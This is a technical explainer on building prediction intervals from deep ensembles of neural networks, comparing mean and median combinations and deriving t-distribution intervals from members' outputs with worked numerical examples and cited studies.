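# Prediction intervals from deep ensembles: member spread, median predictions and the t-distribution

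## What a deep ensemble is and what a prediction interval promises

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained separately on the same task. When the task is to predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the selling price of a house, the networks usually give slightly different answers. Their average, or some other central value, tends to be more accurate than a single network's answer. The spread of the answers gives a first indication of how far to trust that central value. It can also be used to build a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%.

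In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks. They also caution that methods that need less computation may recover much of the benefit, and that common measures overstate the gain unless testers control for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

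### One output and no margin of error

Regression means predicting a number from a set of inputs. A neural network for regression is a function with very many adjustable weights. Training changes those weights step by step until the function's outputs come close to the known outcomes in a set of examples. The usual measure of closeness is the squared error, the sum over all examples of (outcome − output)².

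The output comes without a margin of error because the network is trained to minimize squared error. If two training examples have the same input and their outcomes are 9 and 11, the output with the smallest squared error is the average, 10. If the outcomes were 0 and 20, the best output would still be 10. The user sees the same number in both cases, even though the outcome is far less predictable in the second. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) note in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that squared error does not capture predictive uncertainty.

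For some users this is a serious gap. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) uses networks in place of slow physical simulations of a bumper beam hitting a barrier. A first, single network predicted a peak displacement of about 269 mm where the simulation gave 260 mm, an error of 3.5%. It followed the simulated curve well early in the crash but drifted away from it near the end. Nothing in its output marked the late predictions as less reliable, so an engineer without the simulation would have had no reason to trust them less.

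### The training recipe

The recipe that Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues at DeepMind posted in 2016 is short:

1. Choose one network design and one set of training settings for all M members.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member on the full training set, shuffled into its own random order, without any exchange between members.
4. For a new input x, run every member and collect the outputs m_1(x), m_2(x) and so on up to m_M(x).

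Random starting weights produce different members because training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights that fit the examples about equally well. The starting weights help determine which set a member reaches. A straight-line fit, by contrast, has a single best answer, so training it five times would return the same line each time.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues deliberately trained every member on the full training set. In bagging, an older technique, each member instead trains on N examples drawn at random with replacement from the N in the training set. For large N, such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because the chance of drawing a given example at least once approaches 1 − 1/e. Neural networks generally do better with more data, and they found that bagging made their results worse, while random starting weights and shuffling gave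 enough variety.

The original method also gave each network a second output, the variance output, so that it predicts how noisy the outcome is as well as its average. An optional step, adversarial training, added copies of the training inputs, slightly altered to increase the network's error. Adversarial training made no significant difference on the paper's ten regression datasets. The variance output did matter, but not everyone keeps it. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing? (2025)*, which concerns forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, defines deep ensembles as groups of networks that each predict a whole probability distribution. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) apply the name to any independently trained copies of one design, with or without a variance output. This broader usage has become common.

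The 2016 default was M = 5 members, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg five remains common, with diminishing returns beyond it. The original tests also suggested this. On a large image-recognition benchmark, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, five together had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%. This was a classification task, so it is only a rough guide to regression. The figures also measure only the quality of the combined prediction. The spread, meaning the standard deviation of the members' outputs for one input, is harder to estimate from five members, and Tangsali and colleagues warn that its stability depends on M in the small ensembles that are practical with large models.

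Cost keeps M small. Five members take five times the computing and storage of one. Training them in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the bill. Google DeepMind's global weather model WeatherNext 2 used four independently trained networks. Its successor, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe it, uses two, and adds a form of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to help preserve the spread. (Weather forecasters also speak of "ensemble members", but they mean individual forecasts. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 of those from its two networks.)

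### What an interval covers

Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on fitting straight lines, opens with two questions: what is the average weight of American women aged 18 to 24, and what does one particular woman in that group weigh? The best single guess for both is the average weight in a sample, but the uncertainty is very different. A large enough sample gives the group's average almost exactly, but individual women's weights still vary no matter how large the sample is.

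In symbols, let f(x) be the true average outcome for input x, and let y be one actual outcome. Then

y = f(x) + noise.

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in y that would remain even if we knew f(x) exactly. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about f(x) itself. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals (2025)* attributes it to finite training data and an imperfect learning algorithm. Better data or better training can reduce model uncertainty but not noise.

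A confidence interval is a range that should contain f(x). A prediction interval is a range that should contain a new outcome y, so it has to allow for both model uncertainty and noise. In the Penn State lesson, a straight line relates deaths from skin cancer to latitude. At 40 degrees north, the line gives about 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval for the average over all places at that latitude runs from 144.6 to 155.6. The 95% prediction interval for a single place runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide. Knowing the average exactly would hardly help predict the outcome for a single place. With an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 20 between places, about 95% of places would still lie between 110 and 190.

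The split between noise and model uncertainty depends partly on the model's inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention. In Penn State's weight example, a sample of ten people gives a guess of 158.8 pounds for everybody when height is unknown. When the model includes height, the guess for a woman 64 inches tall drops to 123.9 pounds, and differences that had counted as noise become predictable. The engineering simulations that Tangsali and colleagues study have no noise, because the same input always returns the same result. There f(x) and y are equal, and a prediction interval has to allow only for model error.

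The nominal level of an interval is the probability that its builder attaches to it, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and an interval is calibrated when its coverage equals its nominal level. For a confidence interval, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, take 95% coverage to mean that if someone repeated the entire experiment many times, from drawing the data through training the network to computing the interval, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain f(x). They define coverage for a prediction interval in the same way, with y in place of f(x). In both definitions the 95% describes the procedure, because any single interval either contains the value or doesn't.

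### Why width counts as well

Coverage alone is easy to get by making the interval very wide. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will lie between −90 and 60 degrees Celsius is practically always right, but useless. *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling (2022)* makes the same observation and therefore states the task as the constrained problem of minimizing the interval's expected width (the distance from its lower to its upper end) while keeping coverage at the required rate.

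Prediction intervals can have the right coverage and still be wider than necessary. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round they drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ every time. Another ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. The 90% intervals of the informed forecaster contained 90.0% of the outcomes, and those of the ignorant one contained 90.7%. A coverage test could not have distinguished the two, but the informed forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the other's. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the narrowest distributions that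 are still calibrated, and they call this narrowness sharpness.

A narrow interval is useful only if its coverage is right, because a very narrow interval in the wrong place is worse than a wide one.

### What is inside a member's output

To turn the outputs of an ensemble into an interval, one needs an idea of how those outputs can go wrong. A simple decomposition does most of the work:

m_i(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_i(x).

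Here b is the error shared by all members, and e_i is the error specific to member i. If an unlimited number of members were trained on the same data with the same design and settings, their average output for input x would differ from f(x) by b(x). The error e_i(x) is the difference between member i's output and that average. Sluijterman and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and b comes only from chance variation in the training outcomes. Under the looser definition above, b also includes any error from an unsuitable network design.

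Both kinds of error appeared in the crash study. Chavare trained ten members, using random seeds 0 to 9 to set their starting weights and data order. Nine reached test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. The member with seed 3 trained badly and ended at 6.69%, so its own error was large. On two of the five test crashes, the nine good members agreed almost perfectly but all missed the simulated result, which is a shared error that cannot be detected from agreement between members.

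A smaller ensemble with the same sort of stray member makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that five members, given one input, output

9.8, 9.9, 10.2, 10.5 and 13.1.

The mean is 10.7 and the median, the middle value, is 10.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.81, 0.64, 0.25, 0.04 and 5.76, which add up to 7.5. Dividing by M − 1 = 4 gives the sample variance, s² = 1.875. The spread is its square root, s ≈ 1.37. More than three quarters of the 7.5 comes from the last member.

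If f(x) were 9.5 and the shared error b were 0.7, the members' own errors would be −0.4, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 2.9. In practice f(x) and b are unknown, and subtracting one member's output from another's cancels both.

Turning these five numbers into a prediction interval means choosing where to centre it, how wide to make it and how to check it. The centre could be 10.7 or 10.2, depending on how much weight the stray member should get. For the width, s is the obvious starting point, and with only five members a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, may be the right source for the multiplier. But the spread alone tends to give intervals that are far too narrow. In *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification (2026)*, a range of one standard deviation either side of the prediction held 41.8% of the outcomes, where a calibrated normal distribution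 would hold about 68%. Checking the intervals requires fresh inputs with known outcomes, kept out of training, and a count of how many of those outcomes fall inside their intervals.

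## Choosing the central value: mean or median of the members

For the five outputs 9.8, 9.9, 10.2, 10.5 and 13.1, the choice of centre is between the mean, 10.7, and the median, 10.2.

### What each one estimates

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the members' outputs, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances. In the example, the squared distances add up to 7.5 around the mean of 10.7 and 8.75 around the median of 10.2. The absolute distances add up to 4.8 around the mean and 3.9 around the median.

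The squared-distance rule gives a distant member more influence on c than the absolute-distance rule does. Under squared distance, each member pulls on c in proportion to its distance from c. The pulls balance at 10.7, where the last member lies 2.4 above and the other four lie 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 below, which also adds up to 2.4, so the last member pulls as hard as the other four together. Under absolute distance, every member pulls equally hard. Moving c a small step to the right shortens the distance to every member on the right by that step and lengthens the distance to every member on the left by the same amount. The total is therefore smallest when there are as many members on one side as on the other, however far away they are.

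If the last member had given 10.6 instead of 13.1, the outputs would be symmetric around 10.2, and the mean and median would both be 10.2. Changing that output from 10.6 to 13.1 raises the mean by 0.5, and changing it to 1,000 raises the mean to about 208. The median is 10.2 in all three cases.

When the members are trained to minimize squared error, their median estimates the mean outcome, not the median outcome. House prices, for example, have a long upper tail, so the mean price in a district is higher than the median price. Each member estimates the mean price, and taking the median of the members is a robust way to combine those estimates.

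The squared error of the mean never exceeds the average squared error of the members. If f(x) is 9.5, as before, the members' errors are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 3.6, and their squares average 2.94. The mean's error is 1.2, which gives a squared error of 1.44. The difference, 1.5, equals the average squared distance of the members from their mean, so averaging reduces the squared error more when the members disagree more.

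The median is always at least as close to f(x) as half of the members. If it lies above f(x), then at least half of the members lie at the median or higher, so their errors are at least as large. In the example, the median's error is 0.7, and three of the five members have errors at least that large. The mean has no such guarantee, and its error of 1.2 is larger than the errors of four of the five members.

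### The price of the median

The mean is the better estimator when no member is an outlier. If the members' own errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of five members has a variance of 0.2σ², and their median has a variance of about 0.287σ², which is 43% more. The median of five such members is therefore about as precise as the mean of three and a half.

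If the members' predictions are normally distributed, their median has a higher variance than their mean, even in a large ensemble. For large M, the variance of the median is approximately 1/(4Mp²), where p is the probability density of the members' distribution at its centre. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, p is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance is approximately πσ²/(2M). This is π/2, or about 1.57, times the variance of the mean, σ²/M. The median of 100 members is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64.

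The median's disadvantage applies only to the members' own errors, which may be a small part of the total. If σ² is 0.1, the sample variance of the first four members in the example, and the shared error is still 0.7, the expected squared error for f(x) is 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51 with the mean and 0.49 + 0.029 = 0.519 with the median, a difference of less than 2%. Adding noise in y would reduce the relative difference further.

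A few stray members can make the median less variable than the mean. Suppose that one member in ten has an own error with three times the usual standard deviation σ. For large M, the mean and the median then both have a variance of about 1.8σ²/M. If the stray members' standard deviation is ten times the usual one, the variance of the mean is nearly six times that of the median.

With a failure rate of one in ten, 41% of five-member ensembles contain at least one failed member, and each failed member shifts the mean. The median of five breaks down only when at least three members fail in the same direction, and fewer than 1% of ensembles contain three or more failures.

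A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest outputs and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median. In the example it averages 9.9, 10.2 and 10.5 to give 10.2. For five normal draws its variance is about 0.227σ², which is 14% higher than the mean's, compared with 43% higher for the median. One stray member has little effect on it, but two on the same side can pull it far off, while the median of five stays within the range of the other three.

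### Tests on time series

*Neural Network Ensemble Operators for Time Series Forecasting* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone, 2013) is the largest direct comparison of the mean and median for neural networks. It uses 3,000 monthly economic series from the US Federal Reserve's database and 443 monthly retail series from the UK statistics office. For each series, Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone trained between 10 and 100 small networks of the same design and combined the forecasts by the mean, the median and the mode, which is the point where the forecasts lie most densely. They found the mode by placing a small bell curve on every forecast, adding the curves and taking the highest point of the sum.

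Every model forecast up to 12 months ahead from seven starting dates. The error measure was the average absolute error divided by the average month-to-month change in the training data, so lower is better. The figures below are for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the case closest to a deep ensemble.

| Series | Networks | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic | 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
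| US economic | 100 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| UK retail | 10 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| UK retail | 100 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

The median of 10 networks beat the mean of 100 on both datasets. The mode did best overall with 30 or more networks, but with 10 it was worse than the median on both datasets and worse than the mean on the US series, so it is not an option for the usual deep ensemble of five members. Over all ensemble sizes, the differences between the mean, median and mode were statistically significant on both datasets.

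The table exaggerates the difference for a typical series because a few very difficult series weigh heavily in its averages. For the middle one of the 3,000 US series, the error with 100 networks was 0.64 for the mean, 0.62 for the median and 0.61 for the mode. So most of the median's lead came from a minority of series where some networks went badly wrong. This is expected because stray members shift the mean more than the median.

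Kourentzes and colleagues review earlier studies of combined forecasts, which had mixed results. A 2004 study found the plain average the most accurate, and a 1992 study found no significant difference.

Some well-known forecasting systems use the median. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) took the median of 180 networks, which differed in the error measure used for training (three kinds), the length of history they received as input (six lengths) and their random starting weights. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, this ensemble improved on the competition's winner by 3%. Cutting it from 180 networks to 18 worsened the competition score by less than 0.5%. These results show that a median of networks can forecast very well, but not that a mean would have done worse, because the published tests varied the number of networks and not the way of combining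 them.

Two tests since 2025 used 1,000 networks each and gave opposite results. Seitz, Schmitt and Schiffler (2025), in *Evaluation of Bagging Predictors with Kernel Density Estimation and Bagging Score*, predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. Each network had a different random start and was trained on a different random 70% of the training data. The root-mean-square error was 5.64 for the mean, 4.89 for the median and 4.52 for the point where the networks' predictions were densest. The median's 13% advantage over the mean is large, but it comes from a single dataset with about 100 test measurements.

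Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, forecast the quarterly growth of US GDP over 48 quarters. They used echo state networks, in which the internal weights stay at their random starting values and training sets only the final layer. They tried four network types and four ways of varying the members, and the mean had a lower squared error than the median in all 16 combinations. (All 16 share the same 48 quarters, so they are far from being 16 separate confirmations.)

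When only the random weights varied, the gap between the mean and the median was small. For the best network type, the error was 0.730 with the mean and 0.737 with the median, as a fraction of the error from always forecasting the historical average. The median's lower efficiency can hardly explain even this small gap, because with 1,000 members both the mean and the median have almost no variance left. The members' forecasts must have been slightly skewed, with the mean on the more accurate side.

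The gap grew when the members also differed in their settings, to 0.832 against 0.967 for the same network type. About a fifth of these networks had a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero. Ballarin and colleagues don't explain why the median suffered more, but a plausible reason is that it fell among the many members that hardly reacted to the data, while the mean still moved with those that did. The members of a deep ensemble all share the same settings, so the smaller gap is more relevant to them.

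### What happens when members go wrong

If fewer than half of the members' predictions are bad, the median lies between the smallest and largest good predictions, however extreme the bad ones are. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tested this on simulated robot control, where several overlapping predictions exist for each movement. In 53,704 time steps where at least one but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it in 81% to 93% of cases. Weighted averaging completed 60% of the tasks, and the median and other rank-based methods completed at least 28 percentage points more. When half or more of the predictions were corrupted, the median did leave the clean range, though by much less than the mean. These predictions came from one controller at successive moments rather than from separately trained networks,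 but the bound on the median holds for both.

The choice between mean and median makes little difference when the members are of similar quality. *FORUM* (2026) combined the boxes that several models drew around an object in an image. With nearly equal models, the averages, the median and the medoid (the one box that overlaps most with the others) gave similar results. After one imprecise model joined, the averaged box failed the strict accuracy test far more often, while the medoid did no worse than before. For single numbers and an odd M, the medoid under absolute distance is the median. In *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023), 17 students submitted weekly forecasts of wind, temperature and a stock index through a winter. Mean and median combinations again gave similar results, but 13 or 14 weeks of data were too few to show a modest difference.

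The best-documented case of serious failures comes from the pandemic. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts of deaths from many research teams, and the national public health agency, the CDC, based its official forecasts on the result. At first the hub averaged the teams' forecasts. In July 2020 it changed to the median, and in the same month it added forecasts of cases. (The teams submitted whole probability distributions, and the hub combined them one quantile at a time.)

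In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found that the median of the teams' forecasts usually had a better average score and a better worst case than the mean. The two scored about the same in most weeks, but in a few weeks the mean failed badly, generally because a single team had issued an extreme forecast. Some teams occasionally submitted such forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or oddities in the data. For example, in February 2021 Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths all at once, and different teams' forecasts for the state then differed by orders of magnitude.

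The hub's members were different models from different teams, so their errors varied more than those of five copies of one network. The general pattern still carries over to deep ensembles, in which the median usually improves little on the mean but helps a great deal in rare cases.

### What the median cannot remove

The true value f(x) and the shared error b(x) are the same for all members, so

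median of m_i(x) = f(x) + b(x) + median of e_i(x).

In the example, the median output is 9.5 + 0.7 + 0 = 10.2, which is 0.7 too high even though the median of the own errors is exactly zero. The mean of the own errors is 0.5, so the mean output is 10.7. At best, a robust centre recovers f(x) + b(x), as does the mean of an unlimited number of members. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, a survey by Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), makes the same point that averaging relies on individual errors cancelling and gains little if the models share a bias.

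The COVID-19 forecasts had such a bias. All the combinations that Ray and colleagues tested, both means and medians, tended to overshoot when a wave peaked. The teams' case forecasts also tended to be too low, and the median made this worse because it was usually lower than the mean, which a few teams pulled upwards by forecasting strong growth. For cases, the median's intervals were therefore less well calibrated than the mean's.

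A stray member can cancel a shared error by luck. If the fifth member had missed in the other direction and predicted 7.3, the mean would be 9.54, almost exactly the true 9.5, and the median would be 9.9. A comparison on a handful of cases can therefore favour either the mean or the median by chance.

### A failed run or a warning

If one member gives 13.1 when the other four give about 10, its training may have gone wrong, in which case its output is worthless. Or the training data may provide little information about inputs like this one, so that a well-trained network could reasonably give either answer. Then the odd output is the only visible sign of real uncertainty, and the agreement among the other four is weaker evidence for their answer than it appears.

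Training runs sometimes fail, as with the one badly trained network out of ten in Chavare's crash study. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for a simpler kind of network, most random starts gave similar accuracy but isolated ones could produce large errors.

The hub's records also include an opposite case. In July 2021 only one of the contributing models predicted the rapid rise in cases at the start of the Delta wave, so a median of all the models was bound to miss it. That model had by far the best score at the time. A few weeks later it predicted continued growth while the wave was subsiding, and it had the worst score. A model that disagrees with the rest can therefore be right about one input and wrong about the next, and its past scores are a poor guide to when it will be right.

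In a deep ensemble, comparing the members' errors on many held-out examples usually shows whether an outlying output comes from a failed member or is evidence of uncertainty. A member that does much worse than the others overall, as in the crash study, has failed. It is reasonable to train a replacement from a new random start, provided that the data used to make this decision play no part in the final test of the intervals. A member that is as accurate as the others on ordinary inputs and differs from them only at this x has not failed in this sense, and its output should count as evidence of uncertainty.

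Training more members also helps show whether a stray output is an accident. If one of five members gives a stray output, the true rate of such outputs could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly half. With 20 members, a group of outputs around 13 would probably not be an accident, while a single 13.1 would be much more likely to be one.

Weighting the members by their past accuracy is a more gradual version of the same test, and it works where their accuracy is stable. The hub's weighted median beat the unweighted one for deaths, where a few models were consistently good. For cases it did worse from May 2021 on, because the weights shifted towards a model just as its performance fell. In the GDP study's comparison where only the random weights varied, always following the member with the best record so far gave an error of 0.587, against 0.730 for the plain mean. Both applications had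 a steady supply of new outcomes to update the members' records, which many uses of deep ensembles lack.

### Robust measures of spread

A user who prefers the median as a centre may also want to protect the spread from stray members. The standard tool is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the outputs' absolute distances from their median. In the example, the distances from the median of 10.2 are 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 2.9, so the median absolute deviation is 0.3.

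Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The result here is about 0.44, while the ordinary spread s is 1.37, more than three times as large.

The robust spread of 0.44 is a fair description of the four members that agree, whose own standard deviation is 0.32, but it contains almost no information about the fifth. It would still be 0.44 if that member had predicted 1,000. This is useful if the fifth member is a failed run, but harmful if its prediction is a genuine warning, because the spread is meant to show disagreement and the robust version hides it. A range of two robust spreads around the median runs from about 9.3 to 11.1 and gives no sign that one of the five networks predicted 13.1. A range of two ordinary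 spreads around the mean runs from about 8.0 to 13.4, which includes that prediction.

The robust spread is also a poor estimator when M is small. For five normal draws, it is about 17% too small on average, even with the factor of 1.4826. For large M, it needs nearly three times as many members as s to reach the same precision.

A robust estimate is therefore better suited to the centre of the interval than to its spread. Using the median as the centre limits the damage from a bad member with only a modest loss of precision. A robust spread, however, narrows the interval where the members disagree, and users seldom know that the disagreement is meaningless. A sensible default is to replace members that fail on held-out data, take the median if further failures are likely, and compute the standard deviation s from all the remaining members. However, the t-interval that Sluijterman and colleagues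 derive is centred on the members' mean, so its multiplier is no longer exact when the median is used instead.

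## The t-interval built from the members' outputs

The outputs of the five members in the running example have a mean of 10.7 and a spread s of 1.37. The quickest way to get a 95% interval is to use the normal distribution's multiplier, 1.96, which gives 10.7 ± 1.96·s = 10.7 ± 2.68, or 8.02 to 13.38. This multiplier would be right if 10.7 and 1.37 were the exact mean and standard deviation of the members' distribution, but both are estimates from five outputs. The t-distribution corrects for that. It does not correct for the usually larger problem that the outcome y need not behave like the output of a network.

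### Where the t-distribution comes from

Let μ = f(x) + b(x) be the average output of an unlimited number of members for the input x, and let σ be the standard deviation of the members' own errors. Suppose that these errors are independent and normally distributed. The outputs m_i are then independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Suppose that someone trains one more member. Its output m_new differs from the mean of the first M outputs for two independent reasons. The new member has its own error, with variance σ², and the mean of the first M has an error too, with variance σ²/M. The variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/M), so

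Z = (m_new − mean) / (σ·√(1 + 1/M))

follows a standard normal distribution. If σ were known, the interval mean ± 1.96·σ·√(1 + 1/M) would contain m_new exactly 95% of the time.

In practice σ is unknown, so we use s instead. We can judge how good a substitute s is from how the sum of squared distances from the mean grows as members are added. Adding an output m_new to M existing ones increases the sum by exactly (m_new − mean)²/(1 + 1/M), where the mean is that of the existing outputs. In the example, the first four outputs have a mean of 10.1 and a sum of 0.3. The fifth output, 13.1, adds 3²/1.25 = 7.2, which gives the total of 7.5 found earlier.

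Each of these additions equals σ²Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. The first output adds nothing, since its distance from its own mean is zero, and each later output adds one such term, independent of the others. The sum of squares divided by σ², which is (M − 1)s²/σ², therefore has the same distribution as a sum of M − 1 independent squared standard normals, which is why there are M − 1 degrees of freedom. Five outputs, for example, give four degrees of freedom, because estimating the mean uses one.

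Four pieces of information don't pin σ down well. With five members, s lands between 0.35σ and 1.67σ in 95% of ensembles, and it falls below σ in 59% of them. Putting s in place of σ in the formula for Z gives

T = (m_new − mean) / (s·√(1 + 1/M)).

T varies more than Z because a small s in the denominator can make T very large. T follows the t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution doesn't depend on μ or σ, since μ cancels in the subtraction and σ cancels because the numerator and s are both proportional to it. Statisticians call a quantity like T a pivot. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) uses this case as its example of turning a pivot into a prediction interval, by finding the range that contains T 95% of the time and solving for m_new.

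T follows a t-distribution only if the numerator and s are independent, and the mean and standard deviation of a sample are independent only when the sample comes from a normal distribution.

The method is much older than neural networks. In 1908 William Gosset, a statistician employed by the brewer Guinness, made the t-distribution known in the English-speaking world, and in 1935 R. A. Fisher explained how to predict the next of a series of normal draws with it. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, try Fisher's rule on numbers from 1900. Students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber repeatedly drew 100 balls from an urn with six numbered balls, putting each ball back, and counted how often number 1 came up. The first 19 counts have an average of 16.53 and a standard deviation of 3.32, and the multiplier for 18 degrees of freedom is 2.101. Fisher's rule then gives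 a range from about 9.4 to 23.7 for the 20th count, which was 16. (The tutorial prints 9.55 to 23.51, which is the result without the factor √(1 + 1/19). With 19 numbers the slip hardly matters, but with five it would.)

### The average of all members, or one more member

The same reasoning gives two intervals with different targets. The mean of M members misses μ by an error with variance σ²/M, so

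mean ± t·s/√M

contains μ, the average of an infinitely large ensemble, with 95% probability. Here t is the value that a t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. For the output of one more member, the interval is

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/M).

With M = 5, t is 2.776. In the running example, the interval for the average is 10.7 ± 1.70, or 9.00 to 12.40, and the interval for one more member is 10.7 ± 4.16, or 6.54 to 14.86. The rough interval of ±1.96·s, or ±2.68, is between these two in width and is not the correct interval for either the average or one more member.

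The difference grows with M. The interval for the average shrinks towards zero width, because the average of a very large ensemble has almost no sampling error. The interval for one more member shrinks only to μ ± 1.96σ, because adding members doesn't reduce a single network's error.

The table gives the multiplier for one more member, t·√(1 + 1/M), and how often the rough interval of ±1.96·s would contain that member.

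| Members M | t for M − 1 degrees of freedom | t·√(1 + 1/M) | Share of new members within ±1.96·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.97 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.04 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.37 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 93% |

At M = 5, most of the correction is for the uncertainty in s. Allowing for the uncertain centre raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.15, and also allowing for the uncertain s raises it to 3.04. With two members the multiplier would be 15.6, because two outputs give very little information about σ.

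With five members, the 85% chance that ±1.96·s contains one more member falls to 82% if s has M in its denominator instead of M − 1, because s is then smaller by a factor of √0.8. This mistake is easy to make because the standard formula for combining a deep ensemble's predictions divides by M, as does the standard deviation function in the Python library NumPy by default.

Some published intervals match neither formula. For comparison, Sluijterman and colleagues build a confidence interval from an ordinary deep ensemble by multiplying t by the standard deviation, computed with M in the denominator, without a factor of 1/√M or √(1 + 1/M). In the running example this gives ±3.40. If the assumptions hold, this interval contains μ 99.5% of the time and one more member's output 91% of the time. Readers comparing published coverage figures for "the" t-interval of a deep ensemble should check which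 factor each paper uses.

The t-interval's 95% coverage is an average over ensembles whose members happen to agree closely and ensembles whose members don't. If the five members agree so closely that s is only 0.35σ, the interval for one more member reaches 1.06σ to either side and has about a 67% chance of containing that member. When s is 1.67σ, the chance is practically 100%. Shafer and Vovk describe this in terms of betting. It is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 that the interval will contain the next value before the data arrive, but the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it after seeing them. The user of an ensemble cannot tell from the five outputs alone whether s is small because σ is small or because the members agree by luck.

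### Neither interval has y as its target

An interval for μ shows how precisely M members determine the average of all possible members. An interval for m_new gives a range for another network's output. Someone forecasting house prices wants a range for the price itself, y, which the derivation so far has not included. Tangsali and colleagues similarly warn that the spread of their own ensemble, whose members have no variance output, measures only the disagreement between networks and should not automatically be read as the total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval.

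It is still possible to work out how often the interval for one more member contains y. The outcome is f(x) plus noise, and the members' mean is f(x) + b(x) plus the average of the own errors, so

y − mean = noise − b − (average of the own errors).

Suppose that the noise and the shared error are also independent normal variables with mean zero, where the shared error varies over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment with new training data. Let R be the sum of the noise variance and the shared-error variance, divided by the own-error variance σ². Then y − mean has variance σ²(R + 1/M), whereas the interval for one more member allows for σ²(1 + 1/M). The interval is therefore exact for y only if R = 1, and nothing in the training of a deep ensemble ensures this.

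For any other value of R, the coverage is the probability that a t-distributed variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom lies within

±t·√((1 + 1/M) / (R + 1/M)).

If R is close to zero, as it would be for a noiseless simulation and members that share no error, a nominal 95% interval from five members contains y 99.8% of the time and is needlessly wide. Larger values of R are the more common problem. Suppose that the members' own errors and the shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Then R is 9, and the nominal 95% interval contains y 75% of the time with three members, 63% with five, 55% with ten and 52% with 20. The coverage approaches 49% as M grows.

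So adding members makes the coverage worse. Going from M = 5 to an infinite ensemble reduces the standard deviation of the error y − mean only from 3.03σ to 3σ, but it reduces the interval's average half-width from 2.86σ to 1.96σ. The multiplier is large at small M to allow for the uncertainty in s, and the extra width happens to cover some of the noise as well. Training more members improves the estimate of σ, but σ is the wrong standard deviation for y.

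The ensemble would have R = 1 if y behaved like one more member. This requires y and the members to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) separates this from the weaker assumption that the members are exchangeable only with one another. For a deep ensemble, the weaker assumption is nearly always reasonable because the members come from the same recipe. The shared recipe does not support the stronger assumption, which also depends on how the world generates y.

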